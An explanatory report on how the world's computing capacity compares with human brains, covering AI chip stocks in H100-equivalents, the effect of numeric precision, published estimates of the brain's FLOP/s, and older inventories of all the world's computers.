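# World computing capacity measured in human brains, and how much a year of new hardware adds

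## The question and its units

The world's computing capacity, measured in human brains, is a ratio. The numerator is the number of arithmetic operations that a stock of computers can perform each second. The denominator is an estimate of how many such operations per second would match the work of one human brain. Both halves take the unit FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where an operation is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The division gives a count of brain-equivalents:

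brain-equivalents = stock in FLOP/s ÷ FLOP/s per brain

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that chip companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. The H100 is a data-center chip that Nvidia announced in 2022. It performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so the whole stock performs about 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. If a human brain also performs 10^15 FLOP/s, the stock is equivalent to about 20 million brains, or about 0.25% of the roughly 8 billion people alive.

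The denominator is much less certain than the numerator. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. The method that Carlsmith trusted most gives a range from 10^13 to 10^17. Dividing the same stock of chips by 10^13 gives the equivalent of 2 billion brains, about a quarter of the world's population, while dividing by 10^17 gives 200,000. Carlsmith put the probability that the brain's work requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s at below 10 percent, and at that value the entire stock would equal 20 brains.

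The hardware figure is more certain, but it goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity at 8-bit precision had grown 2.6-fold in a year, so 20 million is a convenient round number and the present count is well above it. That growth seems to conflict with a claim about the same ratio, that a few million new AI chips a year barely change the world total. Whether the claim is true depends on which total it refers to and on the units.

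### Operations, instructions and chips

A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, with a sign, some significant digits, and an exponent that places the point. A chip's rated speed in FLOP/s is the number of floating-point operations it could do each second if all its arithmetic units were always busy. The large-server version of the H100 has 16,896 units for 32-bit arithmetic (Nvidia, 2022). Each unit can do one multiplication and one addition per tick of the chip's clock, which ticks 1.98 billion times a second. The rated speed is therefore 16,896 × 2 × 1.98 billion, or about 67 trillion operations per second (67 teraFLOP/s). Real programs run slower because units sit idle while numbers arrive from memory.

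Older comparisons between machines and brains often use instructions per second, usually counted in millions (MIPS). An instruction is one step of a processor's program, such as fetching a number, adding two numbers, comparing them or jumping to another part of the program. Many instructions involve no arithmetic, while a single instruction on a modern AI chip can trigger hundreds of multiplications, so there is no fixed conversion rate between instructions per second and FLOP/s. An estimate of 10^14 instructions per second for the brain and an estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s may therefore differ by more or less than a factor of ten.

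Most of the growth in the numerator comes from accelerators, chips designed to do many calculations at once. An ordinary processor has a modest number of cores, each working through its own sequence of instructions, while an accelerator gives most of its area to thousands of small arithmetic units that work side by side. This suits AI because training and running a model consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which is easy to split into parts. The leading examples in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs (the H100 is a Hopper), Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium.

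These chips differ a good deal in speed, so a simple count is misleading. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI's database of estimated shipments, divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the H100's peak 8-bit speed as 1,979 teraFLOP/s and rates Nvidia's GB200 at 2.53 H100e. The speed it lists for Amazon's Trainium2 works out at about 0.66 H100e.

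By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips, with a combined computing power of roughly 20 million H100e. The two figures matched because strong and weak chips happened to average about one H100 each, which is no longer true of new shipments. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 TPUs, and Epoch AI put their computing power at 2 million H100e.

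### One chip, several speeds

Numerical precision is the number of bits (binary digits) a computer uses for each number. The FP64 format uses 64 bits, and FP8 uses 8, so FP8 can represent at most 256 values. Scientific simulations often need FP64 because small rounding errors add up over a long calculation. Neural networks work with much less precise numbers, and the common formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, Epoch AI notes. Shorter numbers need less memory and simpler circuits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the storage and doubles the speed.

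Nvidia therefore rates the H100 at several speeds. The last column below shows how many brain-equivalents 20 million actual H100s would supply at each speed, assuming 10^15 FLOP/s per brain. Every count would be a hundred times larger if a brain were assumed to need 10^13 FLOP/s, and a hundred times smaller if it were assumed to need 10^17.

| Number format | H100 peak speed (teraFLOP/s) | Brain-equivalents in 20 million H100s |
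|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 34 | 0.7 million |
| FP64, tensor cores | 67 | 1.3 million |
| FP32 | 67 | 1.3 million |
| TF32, tensor cores | 495 | 10 million |
| FP16, tensor cores | 989 | 20 million |
| FP8, tensor cores | 1,979 | 40 million |

Tensor cores are circuits inside the chip built to multiply small grids of numbers. TF32 is a format for them that takes up 32 bits in memory but drops some of the digits before multiplying. The jump from 67 to 495 teraFLOP/s therefore comes from both the special circuits and the shorter numbers. After that, the speed doubles each time the precision halves. The same chip is 58 times faster with the format at the bottom of the table than with the one at the top.

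Nvidia's specification sheet lists the last three speeds at twice the values in the table. The higher figures assume sparsity, which means that programmers set some of a network's numbers to zero in a regular pattern so that the chip can skip them. The table gives dense speeds, which don't assume any skipping. The two are easy to confuse because 1,979 teraFLOP/s is both the H100's sparse speed at 16 bits and its dense speed at 8 bits.

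Speeds measured at different precisions cannot be added. Suppose a supercomputer runs at 10^18 FLOP/s in FP64 and a cluster of H100s runs at 10^18 FLOP/s in FP8. The sum, 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, is not their combined speed at either precision. In FP64, the cluster would run at about a thirtieth of its FP8 speed, even using its tensor cores. The supercomputer's speed would also be different in FP8, if its chips support that format at all.

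The estimated growth in computing capacity depends heavily on the number format. *GPU Compute*, an issue of the chip industry newsletter The Chip Letter, estimated how much 550,000 H100s, the supposed production for 2023, would add to the world's accessible computing resources. In FP64 they add about 14 exaFLOP/s (14 × 10^18) to an installed base of 25, a rise of 56 percent. In the 32-bit tensor format they add about 400 exaFLOP/s to a base of around 50 in 32-bit arithmetic, a rise of 800 percent. The larger figure is too generous. It implies some 730 teraFLOP/s per chip, well above the dense speed in the table, so it must include sparsity, and it compares tensor speeds with a base in ordinary FP32. But even half that figure would mean an addition of four times the base.

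The choice of number format matters less when comparing AI chips with each other. Their speeds usually scale inversely with the number of bits, as Epoch AI points out, so the ratio between two chips is about the same at 16 bits as at 8. This is why the H100e works as a unit for AI chips. It does not work for laptops or older supercomputers, whose chips gain much less speed from shorter numbers. Neurons do not store numbers in any of these formats, so biology gives no basis for choosing one. Pairing 10^15 FLOP/s per brain with 16-bit chip speeds is therefore a convention, and switching to 8-bit speeds doubles every count of brains.

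### Stock, additions and retirement

The stock is all the computing power that exists at a given moment. Additions are the computing power that companies sell or install over a period, and retirement is the computing power they lose in that period because hardware fails or they switch it off.

A hypothetical data center starts the year with 1,000 H100s. During the year it installs 500 newer chips, each worth 2.5 H100e, and switches off 200 of the old ones. Additions are 1,250 H100e, retirement is 200 H100e, and the stock at the end of the year is 2,050 H100e. The number of chips has risen by 30 percent, while computing power has slightly more than doubled. If the data center buys the same chips again next year, additions will not have grown, but the stock will rise by another 1,250 H100e before retirement.

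News about AI hardware often reports newly added capacity in a way that sounds like total capacity. For example, Epoch AI ran the headline "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months" in October 2026. This describes the amount that companies add each quarter, not the total. Epoch AI finds that this amount has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023.

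Chips also take time to go into operation after they are sold. Assuming this takes one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running. The other 4 million, about a fifth of the AI computing power in the count, were sold in the last quarter of that year.

Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals, but this makes little difference while additions are growing so fast. It estimates that the typical lifespan of an Nvidia AI chip is probably three to six years. If additions grow 2.5-fold a year, the chips that reach the age of four this year amount to about one thirty-ninth of this year's additions (2.5⁴ ≈ 39), and those that reach three amount to about one sixteenth. Retirements would matter far more if sales levelled off, because nearly as many chips would then be retired as added.

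### Three meanings of "world compute"

The narrowest total, the 20 million H100e, covers only AI chips. Epoch AI counts the main accelerators of a handful of designers and leaves out Nvidia's gaming cards and its chips for self-driving cars.

A wider total counts all computers, including phones, laptops, game consoles, ordinary servers and supercomputers as well as accelerators. Nobody has sales records covering all of these, and their speeds are hard to compare because makers quote them in different number formats or not at all.

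The widest total counts all computers plus human brains. Eight billion brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each come to 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s, 400 times the AI-chip total at the end of 2025.

A million new H100s supply 10^21 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, which raises the end-2025 AI-chip total by 5 percent. They raise the total for all computers by a smaller percentage, which depends on how much phones and laptops contribute. If the total also includes human brains, the same chips add at most about 1 percent at 10^13 FLOP/s per brain, about one part in 8,000 at 10^15, and about one part in 800,000 at 10^17. So the claim that millions of accelerators add almost nothing is false for AI chips alone, but it holds for machines and brains together if a brain is worth 10^15 FLOP/s or more.

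### Where the comparison came from

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did much to popularize the comparison. His *Power and Presence* (1998) rated the whole brain at about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, by scaling up from the retina. His journal paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) predicted that cheap machines would reach that level in the 2020s. Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, still used the figure to work out what brain-level hardware would cost.

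The futurist Ray Kurzweil extended the comparison from one brain to the whole human race. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, assumes 10^16 calculations per second per brain and 10 billion brains, for a total of 10^26. The book compares this total with the capacity of one year's new machines, a far more demanding test than comparing it with all existing machines. According to the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, $1,000 would buy about 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, and the world would be spending $10^12 a year on computation, enough for a billion such purchases. One year's new machines would therefore provide at least 10^26 calculations per second, as much as all living human brains together.

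Neither author thought that hardware was sufficient by itself. Carlsmith observes that both men recognised that a computer with the brain's speed still needs software, and gave further arguments to deal with this. Carlsmith is also wary of the word "equivalent", and uses a bridge to explain why. Someone who wants to build a brick bridge can count the bricks in a nearby one and learn that this number is enough, but not how few would do. If the nearby bridge is made of steel, asking how many bricks it is "equivalent" to has no clear answer until the questioner says what the comparison is for.

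A brain-equivalent is best read as an amount of hardware that would probably be enough to do what a brain does with the right program. Twenty million brain-equivalents would not, by themselves, do the work of twenty million people. In machine learning, the program is produced by training, which runs the system many times and so takes far more computation than running it once. Carlsmith gives the example of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which trained on about five million games.

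## How much computation a human brain does

The brain performs no floating-point operations, so researchers have to estimate its speed by converting something they can count or measure into FLOP/s. They might start, for example, from the number of connections between cells, the brain's energy use or the work of one small part of it. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) uses four such conversions. Carlsmith trained as a philosopher and consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists.

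Carlsmith estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do, such as reviewing, within a week, a paper submitted to *Nature*. The computer can use different methods from the brain as long as its results match. He assumes that it has enough memory, and moves data fast enough, to keep all its arithmetic units busy.

### Counting signals between cells

Carlsmith puts most weight on adding up the brain's signals. A brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that send electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels down a long fibre whose branches end at junctions with other neurons, called synapses. Its arrival at a synapse can release chemicals that make the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire a spike of its own. Carlsmith argues that whatever else happens inside a neuron affects the brain's performance only if it changes the signals that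 the neuron sends. A model that reproduced the signals could therefore leave out the rest of the biology. The basic calculation multiplies three numbers:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × operations per spike

A neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses on average, so the whole brain has 10^14 to 10^15. The average spike rate, or how often a neuron fires, is less certain. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates assumed an average of 10 or 100. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, mainly because spikes use energy. Lennie calculated in 2003 that the energy available to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, supports an average of only about 0.16 spikes a second per neuron, and that a rate of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrode recordings may give higher rates because they tend to miss neurons that rarely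 fire. With Carlsmith's figures, between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second.

In the simplest model, each spike that arrives at a synapse takes one operation, which adds the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for this, since one study found at least 4.7 bits of information in the strength of a synapse and another put a neuron's voltage at 6 to 7 bits. If that is right, the estimate is best compared with a chip's 8-bit speed. For the high end, Carlsmith allows 100 operations per spike, which is enough to cover a published figure of 40 operations for modeling how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. The resulting range is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and the working value of 10^15 is its midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

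The computer also has to calculate when each neuron fires. A simple model, in which the neuron adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, takes about a million. Carlsmith uses a range of 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which for 10^11 neurons again gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks learning probably fits into the same range, though not all the experts agreed. Other signals, such as chemicals that diffuse through the tissue, should add little because they are slower or less precisely aimed.

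The weakest step is the number of operations per spike, because a neuron's response to its inputs may be far more complicated than a sum. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron, and needed seven layers to do it accurately. Running their network takes about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each simulated millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Simulating every neuron in the brain this way would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range. Most of the difficulty came from a single type of receptor. When the team removed its effect from the model neuron, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

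Carlsmith treats this as a sign of possible hidden complexity, but not as strong evidence. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might be enough, and they were trying to predict voltages and individual spikes very precisely. Some things, such as hurricanes, can also take a lot of computation to predict without being powerful computers. As a direct test, the team proposed teaching a living neuron a task that their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits.

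Much of a neuron's complexity comes from its dendrites, the branching fibres that receive most of its inputs. Carlsmith uses a toy example to show why dendrites might add little computation. In it, a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs, at one operation each, and then applies a single nonlinear step, such as a threshold, that takes 10 operations, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs first go to 10 branches, each with its own nonlinear step, the total rises only to 1,120. But this example counts every input at every moment, whereas the main estimate counts a synapse only when a spike arrives. If the computer has to update the branches every millisecond, a neuron with 100 or 1,000 of them could need 100 or 1,000 times as much computation as in the main estimate.

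Many brain simulations also update every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. At 1,000 steps a second, this takes 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, and each update may take several operations. Carlsmith assumes that a well-designed program could skip the idle synapses.

Neuroscientists cannot yet settle these questions. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Jonas and Kording tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor, where they could observe and change every part. They found interesting patterns but could not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information using those methods.

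### Scaling up from one part of the brain

One can also estimate the brain's computation without modelling neurons, by measuring how much computation a computer needs to do roughly the same job as one part of the brain and scaling up to the whole. Moravec did this with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He assumed that its job is to detect edges and motion, which takes a computer about 10^9 calculations a second. The whole brain is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second.

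The retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in lighting. Carlsmith estimates, with much uncertainty, that neural networks that predict the retina's actual output need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. The same scaling factors give 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. Those networks may use far more operations than the task requires. Scaling from the retina to the brain is the weakest step in both estimates, because the retina is more specialised than most of the brain and changes less with experience.

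Carlsmith also bases an estimate on the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, takes about 10^9 operations to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, and matching that rate would take the network 10^10 FLOP/s. For the middle estimate, Carlsmith assumes that fully human performance would take 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that this kind of task occupies 1 percent of the visual cortex. The visual cortex has 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons, so the task would occupy 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain. Dividing 10^12 by those shares gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

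The result ranges from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17, depending on how demanding the assumptions are. Two assumptions in the middle of the calculation determine the answer, and Carlsmith calls them "very made-up". The estimate still gives some reassurance that 10^13 to 10^17 is not far too low. Getting well above 10^17 requires assuming that the visual cortex uses only a tiny share of its capacity to recognise a picture, or that the network falls short of human vision by a very large factor.

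### The energy limit

Physics might limit how much computation the brain can do. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain uses about 20 joules a second (20 watts), so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits each second. Ordinary computer arithmetic also erases bits. If each operation erased only one, an ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could reach about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. At eight bits per operation, the limit is about 10^21 FLOP/s. The circuits that chips now use for multiplication erase more bits per operation, which lowers the limit to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

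The bound of 10^21 FLOP/s may not hold, because Landauer's limit applies to erasing bits and the brain may not compute the way chips do. In theory, a machine can carry out very complicated computations while erasing hardly any bits, so a brain could do work that would take an ordinary computer more than 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks this unlikely, partly because several experts were confident that the brain operates far below the bound. One reason they gave is that the brain spends a lot of energy on things other than computing. A typical spike in the cortex uses tens of billions of times kT, the unit of thermal energy used to state Landauer's limit, and much of that energy goes into carrying a signal from one place to another.

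### Traffic between neurons

Brains and computers can also be compared by how fast they move information, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS). In the Graph 500 benchmark, a supercomputer searches a huge random network of points joined by links, called edges, and its score is the number of links it follows each second. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, first published in 2015, treats the brain as such a network, with neurons as points and synapses as links, and counts each spike arriving at a synapse as one traversed edge. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, the brain scores between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

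Traversed edges per second (TEPS) is a useful unit for comparing brains with computers because spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance messages and are relatively easy to count, while nobody knows how many "operations" a neuron performs. Moving data is also a common bottleneck in large computers. The highest-scoring computer in 2014, Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, just above the bottom of the brain's estimated range. Japan's Fugaku later topped the Graph500 ranking with about 2 × 10^14 TEPS, well within that range.

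Both scores depend on the assumption that following a link in the benchmark is as demanding as delivering a spike. The benchmark's networks have about 32 links per point, whereas a neuron has thousands. AI Impacts expects this difference to matter little, but no one can run the benchmark on a brain to check.

To convert TEPS into FLOP/s, AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* compared eight supercomputers and found about 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. If brains had the same ratio, they would perform roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This estimate is not fully independent of the main one, because both start by multiplying the number of synapses by spike rates. It then multiplies by about 530 operations per spike, where Carlsmith uses 1 to 100. The 530 reflects how engineers balance arithmetic against communication in supercomputers, and there is no particular reason to expect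 brains to have evolved the same balance.

The computer scientist Paul Christiano made a looser comparison and got a much lower figure. He judged that the brain's capacity to move information is about equal to that of a V100, an older Nvidia data-center chip, or somewhat worse. If the brain's computing capacity is also comparable to the chip's, the brain performs at most about 10^14 FLOP/s. Carlsmith reports both results without endorsing either.

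### Why published figures differ so much

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10 percent. These probabilities are one person's judgment after weighing the four methods. Carlsmith warns that the experts were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards low figures.

Collections of published estimates look quite different. AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* gives a range of 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, with a median of 10^18, and the organisation's page on FLOPS widens the range to between 10^12 and 10^28. The main reason for the spread is that some authors ask what it would take to match what the brain achieves, and others ask what it would take to simulate its biology. For simulation, the answer depends on how much detail to include. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both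 at Oxford, estimated the cost of a real-time simulation at several levels:

| What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 |
| Electrical behaviour within neurons | 10^22 |
| Concentrations of the chemicals in cells | 10^25 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

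When Sandberg and Bostrom polled a workshop on brain simulation, most people seemed to think that the necessary level of detail lay somewhere between individual spikes and cell chemistry. The computation required still varies by a factor of ten million across that range. Carlsmith also points out that people who attend such workshops may be unusually interested in detailed simulation.

Simulating a machine exactly can take far more computation than doing the same job, as old video games show. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, PCs running at 25 megahertz could play its games passably, but reproducing the console's behaviour exactly took a 3-gigahertz machine, a thousand times faster than the original. Simulating every transistor takes far more computation still. In 2011 the fastest available computer could not do this in real time even for *Pong*, a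 game from 1972.

A brain's output is also tiny compared with the activity that produces it, so measuring the output gives a very different figure from counting the activity. ZME Science reports that Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech reviewed a century of experiments on reaction times, typing and similar tasks, and found that people think and act at roughly 10 bits a second. Choosing the right 10 bits may take an enormous amount of computation, so the low rate does not mean that a slow computer could replace a brain.

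The median of 10^18 FLOP/s comes from a list of estimates that answer different questions, so it does not mean there is a 50 percent chance that the brain needs more than that. If three more people published molecular simulations, the median could rise even though nobody had learned anything new about the brain. AI Impacts also says that it has not checked the estimates it collected and that some do not look credible.

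Many entries on such lists also share the same assumptions. The most common method in Carlsmith's survey of the literature is to multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate, so a flaw in that method would affect every estimate that uses it. Bostrom's 1998 estimate is typical. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second at each synapse and 5 bits per signal, to get about 10^17 operations a second. With Carlsmith's firing rates, the same calculation gives between 2.5 × 10^14 and 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second.

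### A brain on a gaming card

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks even 10^15 FLOP/s is too high. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he asks what hardware could run an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, once researchers have known how to build one for a few years. He is 75 percent confident that a gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, which performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, would be enough.

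Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of signals and takes the low end of each input. He prefers 10^14 synapses to 10^15, because the larger number seems to come from assuming that all neurons have as many connections as the large ones in the cortex. He also thinks 0.1 spikes a second is a better guess than 1, and that one operation per spike is plenty. This gives at most about 10^14 FLOP/s.

Byrnes would then cut the figure by perhaps another factor of 100, because a programmer who understood the brain's methods would not have to imitate its parts. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. He admits that he does not justify the factor of 100, but his conclusion does not depend on it, because 10^14 is already close to the speed of the card.

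Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, accepts 10^14 spikes through synapses a second as a reasonable middle estimate, but argues that a graphics card would process them far below its rated speed. The card reaches that speed only when it multiplies dense grids of numbers, in which nearly every entry matters. In the brain, each neuron connects to a small fraction of the others and few synapses are active at any moment, so a card using dense grids would have to process many zeros. Cannell estimates 10^15 grid entries, most of them zero, updated 100 times a second, which comes to 10^17 FLOP/s.

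Cannell estimates that the card would also have to fetch about one byte from memory for each operation, or 10^14 bytes a second. An RTX 4090 can read only about 10^12 bytes a second, so by this estimate one brain would need about 100 cards, even if fewer could do the arithmetic.

Byrnes replies that the program doesn't need to contain a number for every synapse. He originally guessed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of learned information, which the card could read 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The change weakens this part of his case, because he had assumed a card with 16 gigabytes of memory, but he stands by his overall conclusion.

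Byrnes also compares the brain with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. By his rough figures, one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3 × 10^11 operations, while the language-related tenth of the cortex would use ten times as many in the 0.3 seconds it takes to have a thought. He concludes that the brain's sparse wiring does not make it especially computationally efficient. Cannell answers that the brain learns language from far less data and may use extra computation to do so.

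The two figures describe different programs. Cannell's 10^17 is the computation needed to run a copy of the brain's wiring on a graphics card, and Byrnes's 10^14 is an upper limit for a program that does the same job in a way that suits the card. Nobody has shown that such a program exists for everything a brain does. Byrnes says his estimate is most likely to be wrong if researchers miss some important principle that the brain uses and compensate with much more hardware.

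### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not narrowed the range much. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from the same number but raises it by one to two orders of magnitude on the grounds that the brain is very efficient. Its estimate is 10^24 operations a year, or about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, with a margin of error of a factor of 100 in either direction. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, with a range of 10^15 to 10^17, and counts events at synapses as Carlsmith does. These figures cluster partly because they share a source or a method, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

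*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives much higher estimates of 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FP64 FLOP/s by one method and 6.2 × 10^18 by another. The first method assumes that each of the brain's 86 billion neurons performs 1,000 to 10,000 operations, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. That is the fastest a neuron could fire, given the brief pause it needs after each spike. At an average of one spike a second, the same calculation would give about 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

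*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the science more broadly and finds progress since Carlsmith wrote. Simulations based on the worm's wiring now reproduce some of its behaviours, and large clusters of GPUs have run greatly simplified simulations that approach the scale of a human brain. The main hardware limits on simulating mammal-sized brains are now memory and the speed of connections between chips. This supports Cannell's point about copying the brain's wiring, but leaves open whether a differently designed program would face the same limits.

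Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. Researchers don't yet know which biological details a faithful emulation must include, and Zanichelli and colleagues propose to find out by experiment, starting with worms, fish larvae and fruit flies.

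## Estimating the capacity of all the world's computers

Without complete sales records, researchers estimate the combined power of the world's computers by multiplication, in one of two ways:

capacity = number of devices × speed per device

capacity = money spent on hardware × speed bought per dollar

Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity*, describe both methods and note that the choice usually depends on which records exist. Both give installed capacity, meaning what the machines could do if they all ran at full speed around the clock.

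### Counting devices

Martin Hilbert, then at the University of Southern California, and Priscila López of the Open University of Catalonia made the most thorough count of devices. Their 2011 paper, *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, tracked 60 technologies from 1986 to 2007, using more than 1,100 sources.

Hilbert and López divided computers into two groups. The first is general-purpose computers, whose users decide what the machine does. It includes PCs, servers, supercomputers, game consoles, mobile phones and pocket calculators. The second is application-specific computers, which sit inside other devices and do a fixed job. The inventory covers three kinds of these. Microcontrollers run household appliances and car parts, digital signal processors convert between analog and digital signals in modems and cameras, and graphics processors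 (GPUs) draw images on a screen. Machines of different ages have different speeds, so Hilbert and López estimated the mix of ages in use each year. The totals below are in instructions per second.

| Year | General-purpose computers | Application-specific chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 3.0 × 10^14 | 4.3 × 10^14 | 7.3 × 10^14 |
| 1993 | 4.4 × 10^15 | 1.8 × 10^16 | 2.25 × 10^16 |
| 2000 | 2.9 × 10^17 | 1.5 × 10^18 | 1.8 × 10^18 |
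| 2007 | 6.4 × 10^18 | 1.9 × 10^20 | 1.96 × 10^20 |

General-purpose capacity grew by 61 percent a year over the whole period, and application-specific capacity by 86 percent. The 2011 paper's lower rates of 58 and 83 percent are for capacity per person. By 2007 application-specific chips had about 30 times the capacity of general-purpose machines, or about 97 percent of the total.

In 1986, pocket calculators supplied 41 percent of the world's general-purpose computing capacity. By 2007, PCs supplied 66 percent, game consoles 25 percent, mobile phones 6 percent, and servers and mainframes together only 3 percent.

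Most of the growth came from faster devices. Hilbert (2014) calculates in *How much of the global information and communication explosion* that the number of application-specific chips rose by 14 percent a year and their average speed by 63 percent, which together give the 86 percent (1.14 × 1.63 ≈ 1.86). Growth also accelerated, from 70 percent a year between 1986 and 1993 to 101 percent between 2000 and 2007, mainly because GPUs improved quickly.

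The GPU estimate is also the least reliable part of the inventory. GPUs made up 97 percent of application-specific capacity in 2007, and about 94 percent of the total. Hilbert and López call their count of application-specific chips the "least complete" one, and say that the speed of such chips is often hard to express in instructions per second. They chose that unit because most computer statistics from the 1980s and 1990s used it. The industry usually rates GPUs in FLOP/s, so Hilbert and López had to convert those ratings, with no fixed conversion rate. The total of 2 × 10^20 could therefore be well off even if the count of devices is right. The figure for general-purpose computers is more reliable, but it is only a thirtieth of the total.

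### Dividing spending by price

The inventory stops in 2007, and the later updates on Hilbert's website cover storage and telecommunications but not computing. AI Impacts (2016) instead used spending to estimate the world's computing capacity at the end of 2015.

AI Impacts put annual spending on hardware at $300 billion to $1,500 billion. The range is wide because market estimates vary widely. For example, the data company Statista gave $418 billion for 2012 in one place and $987 billion for 2013 in another. AI Impacts used a price of $3 per gigaFLOP/s (a billion FLOP/s), based on the cheapest GPUs in April 2015. At that price, a year's spending buys between 10^20 and 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s. AI Impacts assumed that hardware lasts about three years and multiplied by three, which gives a total capacity of 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

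Several of these assumptions make the result too high. Much of the hardware people buy costs more per FLOP/s than the cheapest GPU. Multiplying the latest year's purchases by three also assumes that people bought as much computing power in each of the two years before. If purchases had doubled every year, the three-year total would be only 1.75 times the latest year's. Other assumptions could make the result too low, since hardware may last longer than three years and prices had probably fallen since April. AI Impacts guessed that the net error was less than a factor of four, and lowered the bottom of the range to 7.5 × 10^19.

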